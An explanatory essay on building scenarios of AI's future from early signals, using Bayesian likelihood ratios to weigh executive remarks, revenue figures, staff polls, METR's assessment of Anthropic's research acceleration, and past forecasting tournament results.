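# Building scenarios of AI's future from early signals, and mistaking a preferred scenario for the likely one

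## What scenarios, forecasts and signals are

Scenario building means working out several different accounts of an uncertain future. People apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because many decisions depend on how the technology develops, and few decision-makers have good data on that. A science ministry, for instance, may have to decide this year whether to fund a computing centre that will open in 2029. Its officials have read interviews with company staff, heard of very large chip purchases, and seen test results for models that newer ones have since replaced. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote a set of AI scenarios for policymakers in roughly this position, citing the conflicting reports they face about what AI systems can do.

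People build stories of where AI is heading from early signals, and they can come to treat the story they hope for, fear or have publicly backed as the likely one. Using "scenario", "forecast" and "signal" loosely makes that mistake easier, so the terms need some care.

A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, with or without a probability attached. One example is *AI 2027*, a story of rapid automation with dates for its events, which a group of forecasters published in April 2025. A half-page description of a decade in which spending on AI collapses would also be a scenario.

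A *forecast* states how likely an event or a value is, precisely enough for someone to check it later. In this field, a *timeline* is one person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but its wording left room for argument about what would count, so the prediction could not be scored for accuracy. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined much the same event in terms that could be confirmed or refuted, and gave it about a 6% chance, which can be scored.

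A *signal* is an observation that is more likely in some futures than in others. For example, a company might sign a ten-year lease on a data centre because its managers foresee fast progress, or only because they fear losing ground to a rival, so the lease does little to distinguish those two futures. It is, however, evidence against a future in which the company's investors are about to withdraw. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of such evidence by dividing the probability of the observation if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. A *weak signal* is an early, partial and ambiguous sign of a change that may not follow.

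### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred

Futurists usually sort futures into four classes, which Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces to a 1978 article by Henchey. A possible future might happen, perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet. A plausible future could happen, given our current understanding of how the world works. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because current trends point to it. A preferable future is one the speaker thinks ought to happen.

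One event can be judged against all four categories. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. By their definition, this is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Someone who thinks machines need a still undiscovered idea before they can show good research judgement would call reaching that point by the end of 2027 only possible. Someone who thinks present methods could suffice, but sees no trend steep enough to get there that soon, would call it plausible. Lifland and colleagues, writing in November 2026, call it likely, and most of their extrapolations of recent progress land in 2027. But they do not want it to happen. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make its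 aims reliably match what its developers intend, and they would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

They also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their forecast leaves out the future they prefer. People can easily drop such a condition when they repeat a forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%, which is less than even.

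The first three classes are nested, since anything probable is also plausible, and anything plausible is also possible. A preferred future can fall in any of them, because people can want a future that they think is almost out of reach. Each classification is somebody's judgement at a particular date and can change. Voros gives the example of the Apollo 11 moon landing, which people once thought preposterous and which moved through most of the classes before it happened. Judgements about AI have shifted in a similar way. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) advised scenario writers against heroic assumptions about technology, such as the belief that humankind would soon hit the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technical progress. Six years later, Lifland's group forecasts something close to it for the coming year.

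Planners still have reason to consider outcomes that are possible but unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson point out that people treat very small chances as zero. They connect this with American agencies' failure, before September 2001, to act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons.

A *preferred scenario*, as a source of errors of judgement, is any scenario a person favours because they hope for it, fear it, wrote it or have staked something on it. Lifland and colleagues dread rapid automation, but a story about it made several of them well known. That does not make their forecast wrong, but it does mean that disliking an outcome does not prevent someone from favouring a scenario that leads to it.

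### The most likely scenario and the median date

Suppose the ministry's officials have written four scenarios for the years to 2030 and agreed on rough odds:

- AI takes over most AI research: 30%
- AI improves steadily but people still direct the research: 25%
- progress stalls, for technical or financial reasons: 25%
- governments or companies deliberately slow it down: 20%

The first of these is the *modal scenario*, the single most likely one in the set, yet it is 70% likely to be wrong. If the officials planned for it by building a computing centre that makes sense only if AI takes over research, they would probably be making a mistake.

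The modal scenario also depends on how the officials divided the possibilities. If they had treated steady improvement and a stall as one scenario, in which research stays in human hands and nobody deliberately slows it, that scenario would have had 50% and become the mode, without any change in their beliefs about AI. So "our most likely scenario" means little unless the reader knows how finely the other possibilities were divided.

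Adding detail makes a scenario even less likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the most important points. It then had to fill in many specifics that it knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI system would acquire.

Dates raise a similar difficulty. The *median date* is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. The modal year is the single year with the highest chance. The two come apart when the distribution has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented forecast:

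| Year | Chance that the event happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2040 | 27% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | – |

The modal year is 2027, but the cumulative probability passes 50% only in the second half of 2030, so the median is more than three years later. Each late year is unlikely on its own, but there are many of them, and their combined probability makes the median later. If the forecaster now moves five percentage points from 2029 and spreads them over 2031–2040, the median moves about a year later, into 2031, and the mode does not change. An average date would not help here, because it is undefined once the forecaster allows some chance that the event never happens.

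In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that several newspapers had compared the group's old modal year, 2027, with newer figures of other kinds. Some of those figures were medians, and others were the dates a model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the median of the model's own simulations. In April 2025 the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group takes to mean AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, about two and a half years later. Measuring from the modal year instead would make the shift about three and a half years. Lifland also told AXRP that one could debate whether "most likely", for the dates in the AI 2027 story, meant the median or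 the mode.

### Scenario planning at Shell

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell did much to establish the business practice of writing several futures side by side. Pierre Wack, an economist, directed its business environment planning from 1971 to 1981 and later described the work in two articles. The earlier one, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually reasonably accurate. They are based on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at the large shifts, when a company needs them most.

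Shell's first scenarios did not help much. Its French company combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, into four scenarios that led to no decision. Wack's team learned to look first for what he calls predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. He gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which makes it almost certain that something extraordinary will reach each city downstream, and on roughly which day. The true uncertainties are the questions still open after that search.

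In September 1972 Shell's planners showed its top managers six scenarios in two families. One family included a disruption of the oil supply in 1975, and a disruption did come, in the autumn of 1973. In the other family oil stayed plentiful, and the planners built it largely to show what people who expected that future had to assume. One of its scenarios, which they called the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil province at once, producing countries willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident at a time without spare capacity.

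Even so, Wack reports that in the months after those presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He concluded that scenarios had to change the manager's "microcosm", the picture of the world within which a manager weighs alternatives, and that a document that left this picture unchanged would have no effect. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that Shell's later scenarios had a deeper effect because senior leaders took ownership of them, and that the method became established only with training and a redesigned planning system.

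Shell's scenario planning relied partly on prediction. By 1973 Wack's team regarded the disruption as certain and left open only its date, its size and how the various players would react. The scenarios influenced managers partly because they were based on a confident and correct reading of the oil market. Harvard Business Review (2013) held that planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future", which is fair to its purpose but slightly oversimplifies its history. Wack is also describing his own department, and one company's experience cannot establish how much of its later success the scenarios caused.

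### Ansoff and weak signals

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), Igor Ansoff, one of the founders of strategic management, observed that most of the firms caught out by the oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed earlier corporate surprises on a lack of such systems. Ansoff suggested that firms should match their response to what they knew, instead of waiting for information good enough to support a full plan.

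He distinguished five states of knowledge, which Mankelwicz and Kitahara, in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, set out in order:

1. a sense that there is a threat or an opportunity
2. knowledge of where it comes from
3. a basic idea of its nature, size and timing
4. some knowledge of the available responses
5. an outcome that is known, or that one can reasonably project

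A weak signal belongs to the first two, and the response grows as the firm learns more. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025) summarises the scheme as one in which a firm monitors a signal while it is weak and reacts faster as it strengthens. The ministry might start by asking one analyst to follow the subject, then take an inexpensive option on a site and a grid connection, and sign a building contract only once it has some idea of size and timing.

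Ansoff also named three filters that keep information from influencing decisions. An organisation finds information only where it looks, its managers tend to reject what does not fit their experience, and they resist news that threatens their own position. But a ministry that removed all three filters would take in a lot of noise, and Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire stress in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* that people readily find patterns in data that contain none. They argue that advice to search widely without knowing what one is looking for probably makes this error worse.

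Scholars disagree on whether weak signals exist apart from the person who notices them. Venugopal finds that most writers avoid the question and that most of those who address it say no. The disagreement narrows somewhat if a signal is defined by the futures it helps tell apart. A lease or a remark can be more likely in one future than in another even if nobody notices it, but which futures a person thinks to compare depends on the person.

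### Why informal signals matter so much for AI

AI companies hold much of the best evidence on AI's progress. Lifland and colleagues changed their timelines in November 2026 chiefly because of a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4%. If people who study the question full time could be so surprised, officials who have only press reports will naturally turn to statements by AI companies' staff and to the companies' purchases.

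Published readings also go out of date quickly. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the same group's previous assessment, estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the speed of *AI 2027*. The November update puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of that scenario. The two figures measure different things and don't directly contradict each other, but a ministry still using the older one in December would think it had more time than the group now believes.

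Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event in a class of similar cases. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that many questions about catastrophic risk from AI have no such class. Months of organised debate between AI experts and forecasters with strong records failed to bring their estimates together. The essay recommends using scenarios alongside forecasts, partly to find out which questions deserve a forecast. Without a base rate, people can also end up basing their estimates mostly on an informal signal, such as one executive's remark, that should hardly move them if they had a long record of similar cases.

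## How much a single signal should change a view

Suppose the head of an AI company tells an interviewer that AI will soon do most of the work of AI research. One of the ministry's officials had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 20%. How much the remark should change her estimate depends on how likely he would be to make it if the claim is true, and how likely he would be to make it if the claim is false.

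She puts the first probability at 0.9. The second is harder to estimate, because he has money to raise and rivals to keep up with, so he might well make the remark even if the claim is false. She settles on 0.6. In 1,000 situations like hers, the claim would be true in 200, and he would make the remark in 180 of those. The claim would be false in the other 800, and he would make the remark in 480 of those. She would therefore hear the remark 660 times, and the claim would be true in 180 of those cases, or 27%.

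Odds give the same answer with less work:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if true ÷ chance of the signal if false)

A 20% chance is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio (0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5) raises them to 0.375. Dividing 0.375 by 1.375 converts the odds back into a probability of 27%.

Seven percentage points may seem little for a statement from someone so well placed. The 0.6 is what keeps the rise small. Here the first number stays at 0.9 and only the second changes:

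| Chance that he says it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 69% |

People easily stop at asking whether a remark fits the claim, without asking how well it fits the opposite. Nobody can look up the 0.6, but the executive's past remarks help in estimating it. If he said much the same in years when nothing of the kind followed, the number should be high. If she can't choose between 0.4 and 0.8, her belief in the claim should be between 22% and 36%. That range is wide, but even 36% is too low for her to take him at his word.

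### One source and many reports

Over the next week, five colleagues each tell the official that AI is about to take over research. All five got the claim from the same interview. If she starts again from 20% and treats each report as fresh evidence with a ratio of 1.5, she multiplies her odds by about 7.6 and ends up at 65.5%, so she now thinks the claim is more likely true than not. Counted once, the interview would have raised her estimate by only about seven points.

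The remedy is to ask how likely each further report was, given what she had already heard. A colleague who passes on the interview would do so whether or not the claim is true, so his report has a ratio of 1 and she should stay at 27%. A colleague with a friend at the company knows a little more. If he would repeat the claim with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.7 when it is false, she can raise her estimate to 30%.

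In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had annualized revenue (its recent sales projected over a full year) of $70 billion. Investors watch this figure as the clearest signal of demand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Some people also read revenue as a sign of technical progress. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he had data for.

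On 8 October, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Investors had wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, so someone had restated OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's accounting method, which produced the higher figure. Axios and other outlets reported that figure without explaining how it was calculated. When a customer buys $100 of AI services through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

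OpenAI itself had indicated the $70 billion figure, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) noted. An official who read the figure in four newspapers therefore had only one source for it. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that AI shares fell in response to the correction.

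The higher figure was 40% above the lower one. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year, so the error amounts to three or four months of growth, which would hardly change a ten-year plan. The error matters more to anyone judging whether AI's progress is accelerating. If a hypothetical company's revenue, on its own accounting, rises from $45 billion to $50 billion in a quarter, it has grown by 11%. An analyst who compares the old $45 billion with a restated $70 billion will see growth of 56% and may announce a boom.

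### What weakens each kind of signal

Investors are one of the audiences for what executives say about AI progress. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in an offering of $81.3 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪* (2026), a Chinese profile of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Early that month the company had said it was close to its own threshold for drastically accelerated progress, as Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Investors may pay more for shares in such a company. Forecasts of rapid progress also attract talent, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. A company whose rival has just named an early date therefore has a reason to name one too. These incentives raise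 the chance of hearing the claim when it is false. But a company that misleads investors in a share offering risks being sued, and Amodei was at the same time calling for limits on the speed of AI development, which would be odd if he cared only about the share price.

Staff talk has a different weakness, which is that employees' views are not independent. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to apply to an AI company, and those who doubt it are more likely to leave. Employees also read the same internal messages and listen to the same few senior researchers. Fifty of them agreeing is therefore much weaker evidence than fifty strangers agreeing.

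Employees' reports about their own work also need careful interpretation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The evaluators at METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed a more formal staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

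Rumour adds a further distortion, because surprising guesses spread more widely than dull ones. Suppose each of 50 researchers at a company independently has a 5% chance of naming next year as the date if progress is slow, and a 20% chance if it is fast. If the official picked one at random and heard "next year", the ratio would be 4, and her belief that progress is fast would rise from 20% to 50%. But she hears the boldest guess of the 50. The chance that at least one of them says "next year" is 92% even if progress is slow, and close to 100% if it is fast. So the ratio for "someone at the company says next year" is below 1.1, and her belief should rise only to about 21%.

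Spending seems more solid, since talk is cheap and data centres are not. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as an implicit forecast. They put the big technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. They grant that firms with this much at stake are making informed bets, and then give reasons for caution:

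- The firms that spend most also make some of the boldest predictions, so forecast and budget reinforce each other in a circle.
- A firm may spend out of fear of a rival, as in the example of the ten-year lease.
- A few very rich firms have few comparably attractive places to put their money.

The circularity is a form of double counting. Say the official gives the executive's remark a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and his company's chip order a ratio of 2. Multiplying them raises her estimate from 20% to 43%. But if he ordered the chips because of the belief he expressed in the interview, the remark adds little to the evidence from the order, and her estimate should end up only slightly above 33%. Spending differs from the other signals because it can help bring about what it seems to predict. More chips allow larger experiments, so a big order makes fast progress somewhat more likely even if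 the buyer's reasons were poor.

Resignations are hard to interpret because people leave jobs all the time. A company with 4,000 staff and a yearly turnover of 10% loses more than one person a day, and in any year some of those who leave will have serious worries about safety. A departure is stronger evidence if the person gives up a lot of money by going, or if several members of one small team leave within weeks. Even then, it matters which claim the departure supports. A safety researcher who resigns because managers ignored her warnings has given evidence about the managers, but she may have no better idea than her former colleagues of when AI will take over research.

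Officials' remarks and draft policies show what governments are discussing, but some of what officials say comes from the companies. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, written in early 2025, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told Donald Trump shortly before his inauguration that the industry would deliver human-level AI during his term. A foreign ministry that later heard the same prediction from someone in Washington might mistake Altman's claim for a government assessment. Every law begins as a draft. If drafts also circulate in half the cases where no law follows, a draft is twice as likely to appear when a law will pass as when it won't, so an official who gave the law a 10% chance should raise that to 18% after seeing one.

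### When an expected signal does not come

When someone would probably make a remark whether or not it was true, hearing it can raise belief only a little, but its absence can lower belief a lot. In the opening example, the executive had a 0.9 chance of making his remark if the claim was true and a 0.6 chance if it was false. The chances of his not making it were therefore 0.1 and 0.4, a ratio of 0.25. If the interviewer asks him directly and he declines to call the change near, the official's belief should fall from 20% to about 6%.

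The two results, weighted by how likely each is, must also average to the 20% she started with. She expects to hear the remark 66% of the time and not to hear it the other 34%, and 0.66 × 27% plus 0.34 × 6% is about 20%. An official who finds that every possible answer would strengthen her view has made a mistake, most likely by reading the signals to fit a story she already favours.

A missing signal counts as evidence only if a forecaster could have seen it. A company that releases no new model for six months may have stalled, or its staff may be using the new model themselves. Brinsa describes how METR, working at Anthropic, could see when models became available to most employees, including models that Anthropic never released. Outsiders who judged progress by product launches were missing some of the best models. The lack of a launch is therefore only weak evidence against continued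 progress, with a likelihood ratio a little below 1. The lack of any draft bill a month before a parliamentary session ends, however, is close to conclusive evidence that no bill will pass in that session.

### The case for listening to insiders

This discounting can go too far. People inside the companies use models that nobody else has seen, and they know which experiments failed. Sarma and colleagues warn about incentives but accept that the companies hold the most informative data on AI's role in AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and had otherwise kept to its old rate, but that the internal models ruled this out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)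 He adds that people with inside information had been saying loudly, in public, that it pointed to short timelines, and he finds it strange that outsiders were surprised when the evidence supported them.

Some well-informed outsiders expected too little. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's document accompanying its Opus 5.5 model, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave at least 1.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her forecast from that January of how long a software task, measured in human working time, the best model would complete in half of its attempts. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated score of about 12 hours, up from about five, though the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She concluded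 that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

Companies can also have reasons to understate their progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same document, considered it more likely too high than too low, and then added that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. A factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. An official who automatically discounted every company statement as hype would have adjusted this one in the wrong direction.

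Access alone does not make a statement informative. If someone says "two or three years" every year, whatever he sees, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, however much he knows. Axios made roughly this criticism of the industry in early 2025, arguing that "just a few years" is near enough to excite people and far enough off that they will have forgotten the promise by the time it is due. Amodei's dated claims allow a partial check.

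In January 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal he was relatively confident that within two or three years models would appear that gradually became better than people at almost everything, which gives a window from January 2027 to January 2028. At Davos in January 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted AI at the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields in one to two years, which gives the same window. The wording differs, so the two claims may not describe the same thing. Still, a forecaster who always pushes the date back would have said "two or three years" again. Anthropic was a little bolder in its March 2025 submission to the US government, which expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. That window is still open in early December 2026, but the claim was too loose to score, so people may well disagree about whether it came true. In mid-2026 Anthropic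 wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design and develop its own successor without people had not arrived.

His claim about code is easier to check. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In June 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that Anthropic's model Claude wrote 80% of the company's production code. By late October the figure was 90%, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported from the documents for the share offering. For production code at Amodei's own company, the forecast therefore came true nine to thirteen months late. If he meant code everywhere, these figures cannot confirm it. The prediction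 that AI would write essentially all code within a year failed even at Anthropic.

Many people thought the 90% claim was salesmanship, but those who dismissed it outright were less accurate than those who believed it but expected it to come true a year late. An official might therefore give weight to the direction of Amodei's claims and much less to their dates. But this evidence is limited to a few claims by one man, which people remember partly because they were so bold. The wider history of surveys and forecasting tournaments is a better guide to how accurate such predictions usually are.

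A claim can also come true and mean less than it seemed to. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the speed-up in research from that figure, and others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. One reader of his post pointed out that if engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise means that something in this picture is wrong. Perhaps code now takes so little effort that engineers write a great deal they would once have skipped. They may be testing many more product ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

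### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to get past such indirect signals in its study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

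The measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

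The main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, rested on more than the index. It applied to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a person can grade, and most of the team, but not all, held it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but much less sure how much of the change was due to AI. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the company's staff had no consensus.

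METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore cannot check that evidence, and METR wrote that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and defended them on commercial grounds.

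The redactions themselves are little evidence either way. A company with valuable methods would hide them whether AI had doubled its speed or added a tenth, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But the redactions do weaken the report as a signal. Take an official who thought it 20% likely that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress substantially, and suppose METR would reach its conclusion with probability 0.8 if that were true and 0.2 if it were false. The ratio is 4, and she moves to 50%. If the evidence had been public, and independent researchers had checked it and agreed, she might have lowered the 0.2 to 0.05, for a ratio of 16 and a belief of 80%. With these invented but not unreasonable numbers, the redactions leave her 30 percentage points less confident.

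Even so, there are reasons to put METR's ratio fairly high. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose where its findings depended on hidden material. Mowshowitz also reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and people who change their minds contrary to their expectations are usually worth listening to. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, so METR saw what the company was willing to show. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

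Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, and worked out what a doubling would require:

1. Capabilities grow through better software and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the software, software progress must be about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
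2. Software progress depends in turn on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a standard economic model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the speed-up in labour may need to be about ten times.

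Cotra notes that this lines up surprisingly well with the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is some support, but not much. She says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten, so a poll result of 6 or 20 would also have fitted tolerably. When almost any result would have fitted, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Others besides the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts within two weeks of METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects new predictions from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others, and presents them as responses to METR. Each forecaster added some judgement of his own, so the ratio for each new forecast is a little above 1. But an official who reads METR's report and then counts each revised forecast as a further sign of acceleration is mostly counting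 the same evidence again, as in the example of the five colleagues and the interview. Press summaries can also mislead by leaving out qualifications. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention well-specified tasks or the range from 1.3 to 3.

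### A checklist for a signal

Before changing a forecast because of something heard or read, the official can ask:

1. Which exact claim does this bear on, and by what date?
2. How likely was the signal if that claim is false? (A rough number is better than none.)
3. Where did it start, and has that source already counted once?
4. How many people could have said something like this, and why did this remark get through?
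5. What does the speaker gain or lose by saying it, and did he say the same last year?
6. Does the figure use the same definition as the one beside it?
7. What else should have appeared by now if the claim were true, and would anyone outside have seen it?

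## How past readings of AI's progress have turned out

Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of experts, experienced forecasters and interested amateurs to make numerical forecasts about AI. Enough outcomes are now known to see where the forecasts were wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They also included *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

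By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had expected too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems then reached:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
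| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each line, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who failed to foresee it was likely to miss on every line. Multiplying the four ratios together, which gives about 65, therefore greatly overstates the evidence for preferring AI experts. The fair ratio is much closer to that of a single line.

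The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

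Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, but still did not beat the trend line. A ministry with no forecasters of its own could therefore reasonably start with the trend and ask anyone who departs from it for a reason.

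### One-year forecasts for 2025

A trend line works less well when growth speeds up, as it did during the period covered by the next set of forecasts. Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 replied. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X, and they tended to expect fast progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

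| Question | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
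| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
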